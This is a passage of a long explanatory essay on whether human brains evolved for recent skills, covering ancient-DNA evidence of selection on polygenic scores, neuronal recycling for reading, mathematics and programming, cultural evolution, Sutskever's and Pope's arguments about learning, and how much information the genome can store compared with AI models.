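A more direct approach is to use ancient DNA to see how common a variant was at different dates. In April 2026, Akbari, Perry and colleagues did this in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, using DNA from 15,836 people who had lived in Europe and neighbouring parts of Asia over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 present-day people for comparison. Data from 10,016 of the ancient people were new, and Reich said in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that this doubled the amount of ancient human DNA in the literature.

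The main difficulty is migration. Farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe and mixed with local hunters, and herders from the steppe arrived later. If a variant was common among the herders, it became more common in Europe when they came, even if it did nobody any good. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's date helps to predict which variants the person carries once their relatedness to everyone else in the sample has been taken into account. For each variant they fitted the equation

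ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s·t + g,

where p is the variant's frequency in the population a person came from. The ratio p / (1 − p) gives the odds of the variant, and selection of constant strength changes the logarithm of the odds by the same amount in each unit of time t. The constant α sets the present-day level. The term g absorbs differences that follow from ancestry and from random drift, so that relatives and members of the same population are expected to resemble each other. What remains is s, the selection coefficient, or the relative advantage that the variant confers. The test asks whether the equation fits significantly better with some value of s other than zero.

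They ran this test on 9.7 million variants. The typical test statistic was nearly five times as large as chance should produce, so the raw results would have flagged too many variants, and they needed an independent way to set the threshold. They reasoned that a variant under selection must affect the body, so it should be more likely to have a known link to some trait in living people. The stronger the signal of selection, the more often variants did have such a link, until the proportion levelled off. They set the threshold at that point because, if many of the signals beyond it were false, a stricter threshold would have raised the proportion further. In simulations, this pattern appeared only when they included sustained selection in one direction.

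At this threshold, Akbari and colleagues found 479 separate places in the genome, or loci, each with a probability above 99 per cent of having been under directional selection. The previous best scan of this kind had found 21. The new method also rejected 20 of the 38 loci outside the immune region that earlier scans had reported, mostly because migration explained them better, so it was not simply more lenient. A looser threshold gave 7,689 loci, and Akbari and colleagues expect about half of these to be real.

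Among the 410 strong signals outside the immune region, the median selection coefficient was 0.86 per cent. To see what that means, take a variant that starts with a frequency of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Akbari and colleagues count time in units of two generations, 58 years in all, so 10,000 years is 172 units. Over that time selection multiplies the odds by

e^(0.0086 × 172) ≈ 4.4.

The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.49, and the frequency from 10 to 33 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent in the same time would require a coefficient of about 1.8 per cent, which is within the observed range of 0.43 to 4.3 per cent. Applying a coefficient of 0.86 per cent once per generation, instead of once every two, would wrongly give 70 per cent. The formula comes fairly close for a real variant that contributes to straight hair and baldness. With a coefficient of −0.9 per cent, it predicts a fall from about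 50 to 25 per cent over 7,000 years. The variant actually fell to about 20 per cent, and migration could account for the difference.

Directional selection on this scale contradicts Gould's claim that biology stood still. Yet it accounted for only about 2 per cent of all changes in variant frequency; migration and chance caused far more of them. It also seems to differ partly from the process Hawks described. He emphasised new mutations, which arise in greater numbers in a larger population. Akbari and colleagues estimate that about a third of the favoured variants are the original versions of their genes, and that another third are mutations roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had favoured them from the start. In most cases, then, selection acted on variants that people had long carried, probably because conditions had changed.

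Strongly selected variants were five to six times as likely as comparable ones to contribute to blood and immune traits, but no more likely to contribute to mental and neurological traits. A search for strongly selected single variants is poorly suited to traits that depend on thousands of variants with small effects, so it could have missed selection on the brain.

### Adding up thousands of small effects

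To look for weak selection on many variants at once, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores. A polygenic score is a sum of many small genetic associations that statistically predicts a trait in a studied population. Researchers first compare the DNA of a large number of living people with, say, their results on intelligence tests, and estimate how much each variant goes with a higher or lower result. They can then calculate a score for anyone whose DNA they have:

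score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + …,

where G is the number of copies a person has of each variant (0, 1 or 2) and w is the variant's estimated effect. Nothing prevents them from calculating it for a farmer who died 7,000 years ago.

Such a score can change clearly even when the frequency of each variant changes too little to detect. Suppose the score consists of 1,000 variants with equal effects, each at a frequency of 50 per cent. An average person then has 1,000 of the 2,000 possible copies, and the standard deviation is about 22 copies. If every variant becomes just 0.8 percentage points more common, the average rises by about 16.5 copies, or 0.74 standard deviations. Each of these changes would require a selection coefficient of about 0.02 per cent, far below the uncertainty of 0.17 per cent for a single common variant in the ancient data.

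The genetic score that predicts intelligence test results today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, after correction for migration. Other genetic scores also changed.

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change over 10,000 years (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Faster walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
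| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |

The changes in the three scores for test results, income and schooling involve many variants. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 loci, depending on the trait, before the trend lost significance. Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend then faded towards zero.

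They found no trend in the score for brain volume. This agrees with the evidence from recent centuries that skull size can change substantially for other reasons, and it rules out the simple account that selection raised test ability by making brains bigger. However, the score may be too imprecise to show a weak trend.

### Is the rise real?

Several groups once used polygenic scores to report strong selection for height in Europe, but later found that the scores reflected differences in ancestry. Scores for schooling could have the same problem. If people with more steppe ancestry lived in regions with better schools, variants common among steppe herders would appear to increase schooling. The herders' arrival would then look like selection for schooling.

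The correction for relatedness is meant to prevent this, and it seems to work for height. The uncorrected ancient data show a very large trend in the height score, which disappears when the correction is applied. Akbari and colleagues also did two independent checks, both on years of schooling, for which the largest studies were available.

The first check used effects estimated from studies of East Asians instead of Europeans. A link between ancestry and schooling within Europe cannot distort those estimates, because East Asia's population history is unrelated to that link. The trend in ancient West Eurasians still appeared in all three statistical tests, and in each test the probability of it arising by chance was less than 1 in 10,000.

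The second check used family data to separate a variant's effect on a child from the effect of growing up with parents who carry it. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives, so researchers can compare the copies that parents passed on with those they did not. The evidence from this check was weaker. The three tests gave p-values between 0.016 and 0.029, which pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but not a stricter one that allows for the number of traits examined. The tests are also closely correlated, so their results are not three independent confirmations.

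Together, these checks make it likely that selection, and not just migration, changed the frequency of variants associated with longer schooling. They support the rise in the intelligence score only indirectly, because that score only partly overlaps with the schooling score.

### Why the score is not a measure of ancient intelligence

A change in a score can be real even if nobody knows what effect it had on people at the time. For nearly all of the period, no one in the region took tests, earned a salary or went to school, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affected, as Akbari and colleagues stress.

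Metabolism is one possible explanation. The variants that go with higher test results and longer schooling today overlap heavily with those that go with less body fat and a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. If a farming diet made a tendency to store fat harmful, selection against it could have raised the intelligence score as a side effect. Selection for intelligence could also have reduced the tendency to store fat. The researchers tried to narrow down the possibilities by splitting the schooling score into a part that reflects test ability and a part that reflects other things, such as persistence. Both parts had risen by amounts too similar to distinguish.

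The timing also fits poorly with selection for anything like scholarship, since the rise faded about 2,000 years ago, before most people in the region could read. Over the past century the trend reversed in Iceland, where the average score fell because people with higher scores for schooling had fewer children.

A score worked out in one society may not mean the same thing in another. Even a single variant can have different effects in different groups of people. Bishop describes a study of 440 adolescent twins and their parents from the general population, in which about half of the associations between variants of KIAA0319 and reading ran in the opposite direction to those in people with dyslexia. One possible reason is that a measured variant is often only a marker for an unmeasured one nearby, and the two may not be inherited together in every population. The East Asian check gives some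 reassurance, but both groups it compares live in modern societies with schools, so it cannot show how the same variants affected children in past herding societies.

A rough conversion into test results still helps show the scale. It requires the correlation between the score and actual test results, which Akbari and colleagues do not give. If the correlation is 0.2, a plausible value for scores of this kind, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would correspond to a rise of 0.74 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations in test results, or about 2 IQ points. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 3 points.

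Neither number is an estimate of how much cleverer people became. Part of the correlation reflects family background rather than the variants themselves, which would make the true effect smaller. But the score misses most of the variants that matter, and if selection also changed how common those were, the effect could be considerably larger. In a different environment, the same variants might have had no effect on thinking, or the opposite effect. The study does not establish genetic causes for differences between living populations.

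### New frequencies and old designs

Gould's claim that nothing changed is wrong, and the first premise of the argument from old hardware needs more careful wording. Variants that affect the brain did change in frequency after farming began, at least in West Eurasia. But existing variants can become more or less common without producing a new brain design. In the example with 1,000 variants, the average person went from carrying 1,000 copies to about 1,016, and every variant was already in the population at the start. The ancient DNA gives no evidence of a new brain region, a new type of neuron or a new rule for changing synapses.

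The trend implies that the average score 10,000 years ago was 0.74 standard deviations below today's. If scores have a bell-shaped distribution, about 23% of people in the region today have scores below that, and the great majority of them learn to read.

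## How can such an old brain learn to read, do mathematics and program?

Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until a few hundred years ago most people never learned it. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) conclude from these dates, in *The reading brain*, that the brain circuits people use for reading cannot have evolved for it. Five thousand years is fewer than 200 generations, and in most of them so few people could read that the skill can hardly have affected how many children survived. Programming is far younger than writing, so brain circuits have had even less time to evolve for it.

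The Institut du Cerveau in Paris holds that a newborn's brain today is no different from one of ten thousand years ago. That is slightly too strong, because ancient DNA shows that some genetic variants associated with longer schooling became more common. But nobody has found a genetic change that would explain how a species without writing came to run schools and software companies, so most of the explanation has to lie in what people do with the brains they are born with.

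### How the brain makes room for reading

In 2007 the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that people learn to read by neuronal recycling, in which reading takes over part of a circuit that already does something similar, such as recognising objects, and keeps many of that circuit's limits. An invention can succeed only if it finds circuits close enough to the required function and plastic enough to change, which Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes as a "neuronal niche". In his lecture slides for the Collège de France (2006), Dehaene emphasised that genes lay down the brain's architecture and that a culture can add only what fits within the fringe of plasticity they leave.

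If this is right, readers of different scripts should use the same part of the brain, and they do use the same patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area. A patient with epilepsy could no longer read normally after surgeons removed this region, so it is necessary for fluent reading. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring explain its location by its connections. The region receives detailed input from the centre of the visual field, and even in infants it has links to language areas. Long before writing existed, people probably used those links to match lip movements to sounds and objects to names.

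The best-known test compared adults who could read with adults who could not. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Brazilian and Portuguese adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school as children. The researchers needed the late learners to separate the effects of reading from those of school.

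The scanner measured blood flow, a sign of nerve-cell activity, while people looked at sentences, strings of letters, faces, houses and tools. In the visual word form area, the response to letters rose with reading speed, which accounted for nearly half of the variation between people. This was also true among those who had never been to school, so learning to read in adulthood seems to be enough to produce the effect. The Brazilian late learners also used a wider network in both hemispheres, much as young children do when they start to read.

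Nobody had assigned these adults to read or not to read, so other differences between their lives could have contributed. Teaching experiments reduce this problem. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, taught 21 Hindi-speaking adults for six months and compared them with nine who had no lessons. The pupils' average score for knowing written characters rose from 10 to 34, and their average for reading words rose from less than one to seven. The untaught group did not improve. Activity in the pupils' visual cortex also became more closely coordinated with activity in deeper structures that help direct the eyes and attention. But 21 of the 51 people who began the study dropped out or had unusable scans. The comparison group was also given nothing else to do instead of the lessons, so practice with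 any intricate shapes might have had the same effect.

Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, ran a randomised trial with five-year-olds. Each child spent 30 hours over two weeks in a class on either letters and their sounds or spoken vocabulary and grammar. Afterwards the two groups differed in how strongly the future reading area responded to words compared with cars. Most of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group, which the researchers had not expected. The children who had learned letters still did not have an area selective for words.

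Recycling also suggests that older abilities should weaken somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. In the study by Dehaene and colleagues, the reading area responded less to faces in literate adults than in illiterate adults of similar social and economic status, but the strongest responses to faces, in nearby areas, were no weaker. A study of more than ninety adults in India found no loss of response to faces, houses or tools, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019). Yeatman and colleagues tested whether the children whose response to words grew most also had the largest fall in response to faces, but in the letters class the two responses tended to rise together. Competition between words and older categories may take years to appear, since Yeatman and colleagues cite another study in which word areas expanded during elementary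 school into areas that had responded to limbs.

The clearest drawback of using old circuits is that they keep working in their old ways. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* points out that the visual system at first treats mirror images as equivalent. This makes sense for recognizing an animal, which may face left or right, but it makes b and d look like the same letter, so beginning readers have to learn to tell them apart.

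For people to learn to read, genes have to supply a system for recognising objects, connections from it to language, and synapses that change with practice. People had all of these before writing was invented, so none of these findings requires a gene for reading.

### Numbers and programs

Arithmetic also has an old starting point. Monkeys have neurons that respond most to a particular number of objects, and The Transmitter's *Mathematical brains* reports nearly identical ones in crows. Their tuning is approximate, so a neuron that prefers four objects also responds to three or five. *Built to Adapt*, a review by Hauptman, Liu and Bedny (2024), notes that infants can estimate quantities from birth. How easily two quantities can be told apart depends on their ratio, so 50 dots are as easy to tell from 100 as 5 are from 10, while 90 are harder to tell from 100.

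Exact arithmetic is very different from this. Children take years to learn what number words mean. The Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has words only for roughly one, roughly two and many, perform differently on some tasks from speakers of languages with exact number words. A computer program trained on brain scans to recognise how many dots a person is looking at fails when the person is working with digits. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that slightly modified number circuits cannot explain mathematics on their own. They think people also depend on a general reasoning network in the frontal and parietal lobes, which handles many kinds of rules and abstract variables.

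Programming depends heavily on the same network. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* found that the brain's language system responded weakly or not at all to code, even though code borrows English words. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned programmers with an average of 11 years' experience and found that code and formal logic used overlapping regions.

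Experts' brains might have adapted to programming, so Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, scanned 22 students before and after a first course in the programming language Python. Before the course, the students read plain-English descriptions of short programs, and afterward they read the programs themselves. Both tasks activated the reasoning network. Both before and after the course, the pattern of activity there differed between "for" loops, which repeat an operation, and "if" conditions, which carry it out only in some cases.

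In *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (Rosen, 2025), Bedny suggests that we might even be born with the capacity to code. The experiment cannot show that, because university students have spent more than a decade at school and could have learned to handle repetition and conditions there, or from recipes and board games. Comparing them with unschooled adults, as was done for reading, would be a better test.

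Experience can also change the function of brain tissue more drastically. In people born blind, areas that normally process vision take part in language and mathematics. Hauptman and colleagues infer that the human cortex is more flexible than the original recycling hypothesis suggests.

### What culture adds

People began to reuse old brain circuits for algebra only recently because somebody had to invent algebra first, and its inventors needed earlier inventions. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is about this process of cumulative culture. One of his cases is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared. The explorers ate it without the full preparation, grew weaker and died. There is no reason to think their brains were worse than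 those of the locals, and they had every reason to think hard, but they lacked the recipe that the locals had inherited.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that culture passes on ways of thinking as well as facts and techniques. She thinks children learn to imitate, understand other minds and even use language much as they learn to read, through general learning processes and contact with other people. Hauptman and colleagues agree that experience can give the brain abilities that genes do not specify, but they think evolution prepared people for language and social understanding in a way it did not prepare them for reading. Deaf children without access to a sign language invent gesture systems with key features of natural languages, while attempts to teach language to chimpanzees have failed. Heyes's account therefore fits reading and exact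 counting well, but looks too strong for language.

Rising test scores suggest that culture can quickly change how people reason. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined the results of nearly four million people in 31 countries over about a century and found that average scores had risen by about 2.8 IQ points per decade. Scores rose faster on problems with unfamiliar patterns (4.1 points) than on tests of acquired knowledge (2.1 points). This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. At 2.8 points per decade, scores rise 28 points in a century, which is about ten times the genetic trend over the past 10,000 years when that trend is roughly converted to IQ points.

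A century is only about four generations, too few for selection to explain such a rise in scores. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) tested whether changes in which families had children could explain the trend in Norway. They compared brothers and found that scores rose and later fell within families, so the cause must have been environmental.

A gain of 28 points is too large to take literally. It would mean that people a century earlier had an average IQ of about 72 on the later scale, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet those people ran railways and parliaments. Flynn thought that school and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases, which raises scores on intelligence tests. Better health and nutrition may have helped too. If Flynn is right, the tests partly measure a way of thinking that people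 learn from their culture, as Heyes would expect.

### A billion updates against one

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, tried to put a number on the difference in speed between learning and selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supposes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion,

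which he gives as about 1.2 billion. Over the same period, selection updates the genes of the population once. In Pope's simplified picture of other animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. People pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

On this account, brains had been learning quickly all along, and human abilities grew suddenly once the results began to accumulate, with no need for a sudden improvement in brains themselves. Pope concludes that human history is no reason to expect a similar leap in AI, because developers do not run billions of steps of learning and then discard nearly all the results.

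The calculation depends on some large assumptions. Two updates per second is a round number that Pope considers conservative, and he counts nights as well as days. Using a generation of 27 years would make the total 1.7 billion, which is not an important difference. A more important assumption is that a brain update is worth at least as much as a round of selection. A round of selection acts on many variants across a population, while a brain update may record only a minor fact, such as where somebody left a spoon. People also learn many of the same things, so most of what they learn adds nothing new to the culture.

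The fraction of one in 10,000 is an assumption too. In Perreault's comparison, the typical artefact changed about seven times as much in a thousand years as the typical animal, far less than Pope's factor of 100,000. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. Pope is very likely right that culture has changed faster than genes, but he did not measure how much faster.

### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

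Culture explains where the lessons come from, but not why people can learn from them so quickly. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever made a four-step argument about the learner.

1. An inherited prior may explain why people see and move so well.
2. People also learn mathematics and coding well.
3. These skills are too recent for selection to have supplied a prior.
4. So people probably have a better general method of learning, not just a complicated prior.

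Sutskever conceded to Patel that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but he claimed that people are better at learning. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used to pretrain a model and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

The first step is plausible, especially for movement. Sutskever pointed out that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but seem far from being able to pick up a new skill quickly in the real world, as people do. His example for vision is weaker. He remembers recognising cars well enough for driving when he was five, although he had spent most of his life at home. But a five-year-old has had about 20,000 waking hours to learn to see, so experience may explain much of the skill.

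The second step needs qualification, because many people learn mathematics poorly. In the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's international school tests, 31 per cent of fifteen-year-olds in member countries did not reach Level 2, which includes tasks such as converting a price into another currency. Most had been at school for about nine years. Not everyone learns to read well either. Church-Lang (2015), in *Behavioural and Cerebral Changes Induced by Reading Acquisition*, cites a 2009 estimate that up to 17 per cent of American adults read no better than a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). Some of the difficulty lies in the learner. *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia* reports that teaching enlarged the reading area in children with dyslexia, but large differences from typical readers remained.

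Children learn to walk and talk without lessons, and far fewer of them fail. This suggests that evolution prepared people better for some skills than for others, and that a general learning method cannot be the whole explanation. Still, Sutskever's argument holds even if some people fail to learn mathematics, as long as those who do learn it need much less material than a machine does.

The third step is true of mathematics and coding as whole skills, but not of the abilities that make them up. Reading is just as recent, and it depends on much older brain circuits for objects and speech. Inherited biases about quantities, space, causes and rules could likewise help with mathematics, even though natural selection never favoured the ability to solve equations.

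Culture may also have adapted to the brain. *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, 2008) argues that languages change much faster than genes, and that features that are hard for children to learn tend to disappear. Languages therefore come to suit the brain without the brain having to adapt to them. Dehaene thinks this holds for much more than language, and writes in Scientific American's *The Brain and the Written Word* that "culture evolved to be learnable by the brain".

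Notation could have changed in the same way. Long multiplication is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, and the designers of programming languages often try to make code readable. People may therefore seem talented at these subjects partly because generations of users dropped whatever confused them. This explanation is limited, because an easier notation cannot make a false theorem true or a faulty program work.

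Sutskever's own example of driving also makes the conclusion less clear. He says a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without an external teacher to score each action, because the learner can already sense how well things are going. In machine learning, such a running estimate is called a value function. Sutskever suggests that emotions shape the human value function, and that those emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors. If so, an inherited mechanism helps explain how people learn a recent skill. That mechanism may be simple and useful almost everywhere, but it is still a prior. His argument therefore counts more against a long inherited list of facts about mathematics than against a few general biases.

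### Can a prior be told apart from an algorithm?

Here, an algorithm is the procedure a learner uses to draw conclusions from data. It is hard to separate from the learner's prior because we can infer the prior only from the conclusions the learner reaches.

In a small example of the problem, ten cards lie on a table, each black or white on its hidden side. A learner has turned over six and has to predict the colors of the other four, which have 16 possible combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, one combination matches all four predictions, four match three, six match two, four match one, and one matches none. The average over all 16 is two correct predictions out of four, the same as for tossing a coin.

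In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general version of this, now called the no-free-lunch result. If every possible world counts equally, all learners are equally good on average at predicting cases they have not seen. A learner can do better than chance only if some worlds are more likely than others and its assumptions favor the likely ones, so a successful learner must contain something that works like a prior.

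The result doesn't refute Sutskever, because the world people live in is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Most long sequences of black and white cards have no pattern, while mathematics, code and traffic are full of patterns. A learner that favours simple patterns, or expects complicated things to consist of reusable parts, could do well at all three, and to an observer this broad prior would look much like a better algorithm.

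Two learners with the same prior can still differ in how well they use the data. Suppose both assume that the data follow a straight line. One calculates the line that best fits all the points. The other starts with an arbitrary line, adjusts it slightly after each point and stops after one pass. If both then receive exact copies of the points, the first learner gives the same answer as before, but the second improves because its algorithm did not extract everything from the data the first time.

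We can test how fully a learner uses its examples by showing them to it again. If it improves a lot, it did not use them fully the first time. Engineers often train networks on the same data several times because the networks keep improving, so a better algorithm could learn more from the first pass. People also benefit from repetition, but this may be because they forgot part of what they saw.

Another test could show how specific the human advantage is. Researchers would give people and machines two sets of new tasks, matched in complexity and amount of data. One set would follow the regularities of the natural world, such as solid objects moving along continuous paths, and the other would follow arbitrary rules generated by a computer. The human advantage should shrink or vanish on the arbitrary tasks if it comes from detailed inherited knowledge of the world, but much of it should remain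 if it comes from a better general method or a very broad prior. The participants would have to be young children, or the machines would need comparable experience beforehand, because adults bring decades of learning to any task.

The evidence from people born blind partly supports Sutskever. If tissue that normally handles vision can take part in mathematics, at least some of the brain's learning machinery is not tied to one kind of content. But this flexibility does not show that the machinery needs little data.

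Sutskever takes people as proof that a machine could learn this way too, and says he has ideas about the principle that he cannot discuss publicly. He also told Patel that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle. If a single neuron computes as much as a small network, the usual comparison between synapses and parameters underestimates the brain's computing power. A machine could then use the right learning principle and still need far more computing power than that comparison suggests.

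## How much can evolution store in the genome?

Whatever prepares a baby's brain to learn has to pass through a fertilised egg, mainly as DNA, so the capacity of DNA limits how detailed an inherited prior can be. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and picking one of four takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, published in 2022, gives the length as 3,054,815,472 base pairs. The two bases in a pair determine each other, so each pair counts once:

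3,054,815,472 × 2 ≈ 6.1 billion bits ≈ 0.76 gigabytes.

Everyone has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they differ at only about one position in a thousand, so the second copy adds little information.

Much of this DNA seems to do nothing. Only 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins. Other stretches control when and where cells make those proteins, and geneticists look for them by comparing species. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but selection removes harmful ones, so a sequence that has changed unusually little over millions of years probably has a function. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimate that selection preserves 8.2 per cent of the genome in this way. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports a newer estimate of at least 11.6 per cent, or 332 million bases, based on 240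 mammals.

At two bits each, 332 million bases could hold 83 megabytes. They probably hold less, because several different sequences can often do the same job. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) make this point in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, and add that the rest of the genome could contain a good deal of information in total, spread over many positions whose individual effects are too weak to detect. So 83 megabytes is a rough estimate of the information in use for the whole body, not just the brain, and 0.76 gigabytes is the upper limit.

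### From a worm's brain to a human one

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. Naming one of 302 neurons takes log₂ 302 ≈ 8.2 bits, so listing every synapse's target would take about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, enough for more than three thousand such lists. Zador writes in *A critique of pure learning* that the genome can encode the wiring as a lookup table in such a case.

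That is impossible for the human brain. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any synapse is. This is 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and more than five million times that of the functional part. A cleverer list would not help much. The order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter, but leaving it out only reduces the cost to about 28 bits per synapse.

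Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A large-brained animal passes on its brain design in a genome that holds far less information than the finished wiring diagram, so its genes must specify rules for growing connections.

### Was evolution our pretraining?

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the human genome is too small to contain the parameters that evolution supposedly trained. The genome is 3 gigabytes, he says, while frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters and take up terabytes. He is answering people who think it unfair to compare a child's data with a machine's, who often say that evolution was the child's pretraining. He concludes that the equivalent of parameter training happens within a lifetime, and that evolution more likely found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings an engineer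 chooses before training, such as the number of layers in a network. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce, and does much the same job as a reward function.

The figure of 3 gigabytes is four times too high. It is the size of the genome as a text file, which uses eight bits for each base when two are enough. Correcting it strengthens Patel's argument, because his 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 10 terabytes, which is about 13,000 times the capacity of the genome instead of 3,300 times.

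| What is stored | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Wiring list for *C. elegans* | 7 kilobytes |
| Functional part of the human genome | 83 megabytes |
| Whole human genome | 0.76 gigabytes |
| Frontier model with 5 trillion parameters | 10 terabytes |
| Wiring list for a human brain | 460 terabytes |

Patel had made the same argument to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in October 2025. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy agreed that DNA is miraculously compressed and includes learning algorithms. Zador draws a similar contrast between engineers, who usually start from all or most of a trained network's connections when adapting it to a new task, and animals, which inherit only what fits in the genome.

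Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist, suspects that evolution put much of its complexity into loss functions. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the brain may have many of them, for different areas and stages of development, and compared them to "a lot of Python code". He illustrated this with a theory by Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In Byrnes's theory, genes wire up a crude detector for small, dark things that move quickly towards the body, and the animal flinches when the detector fires. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the brain knows. Eventually the word "spider" can cause alarm, though no gene contains any information about words. The theory is speculative, but it shows how a small genome could, through learning, influence behaviour in situations that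 never arose during evolution.

The genome is too small for people to inherit anything like a full set of trained parameters. A pretrained model stores a huge number of specific facts, such as the dates of battles, that cannot be derived from a shorter rule, and a genome has no room for them. But pretraining also teaches a model general patterns, some of which may be compact enough to inherit. We cannot determine by counting bits how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from these patterns rather than from the specific facts.

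### A few bits can impose a strong bias

A short description can produce a very large structure. Zador's simplest example is a nervous system in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. That rule could wire up a hundred neurons or a hundred billion, although the result would not be very interesting. A more useful description would be the rules of Go plus an instruction to find the network that plays it as well as possible. This is also short, but only because nearly all the details of the network have to be found by a long search.

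In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) gives an example of a small assumption making a large difference. A learner sees four binary numbers (0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100), each paired with itself as the output, and must then give the output for 1111. People answer 1111, but a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, typically answers 1110 because the last digit was 0 in every example.

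There are 16 possible inputs and 16 possible outputs for each, so the number of possible rules is 16¹⁶, or 2⁶⁴. The four examples leave 2⁴⁸ of them. If the learner assumes that the same rule applies to every digit separately, only four rules are possible (copy the digit, flip it, always write 0 or always write 1), and the first example is enough to pick out the right one. This one-sentence assumption rules out far more rules than the four examples do. Marcus's example does not show that people are born with this assumption, since adults have been copying things all their lives.

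Convolution builds much the same assumption into machine vision. Suppose a network layer turns a picture of 100 by 100 pixels into a map of the same size. If every point on the map has its own connection to every pixel, the layer has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million parameters. A convolutional layer instead connects each point to a small patch, say 5 by 5 pixels, and uses the same 25 parameters at every position. A programmer can specify such a layer in one line of code.

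This reduces the data needed because whatever the layer learns in one place applies everywhere. If a training picture has a vertical edge in its top left corner, training on it adjusts the same 25 parameters that the layer uses to detect edges at the bottom right. The layer with 100 million parameters has to learn about edges separately in each position. Zador describes convolution as the kind of innate constraint we would expect evolution to produce in animals, and notes that the structure of the visual system partly inspired it.

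Genes cannot copy the method exactly, because synapses in different parts of the brain are physically separate and learning at one does not automatically change the others. But genes can make many patches of brain tissue grow by the same rules. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. This would save space in the genome, but each copy would still have to learn from its own input.

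*The Genomic Code* offers a more general account of how a genome can contain so much structure in so little space. It compares the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. If an autoencoder is trained on pictures of horses, this layer can't hold every picture, so the network has to encode what horses have in common, which it can then use to generate new horses. In this comparison, evolution compresses information into the genome, and the embryo unpacks it as it grows. Unlike the network, the embryo has to build its own unpacking machinery along the way.

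Many steps of growth also follow from the physics and chemistry of cells, so the genome does not have to encode them, much as a bread recipe need not explain how yeast makes gas. But physics and chemistry probably add little to what a brain inherits about the world, because they are the same in jellyfish and humans and therefore cannot explain any bias that makes humans better at arithmetic.

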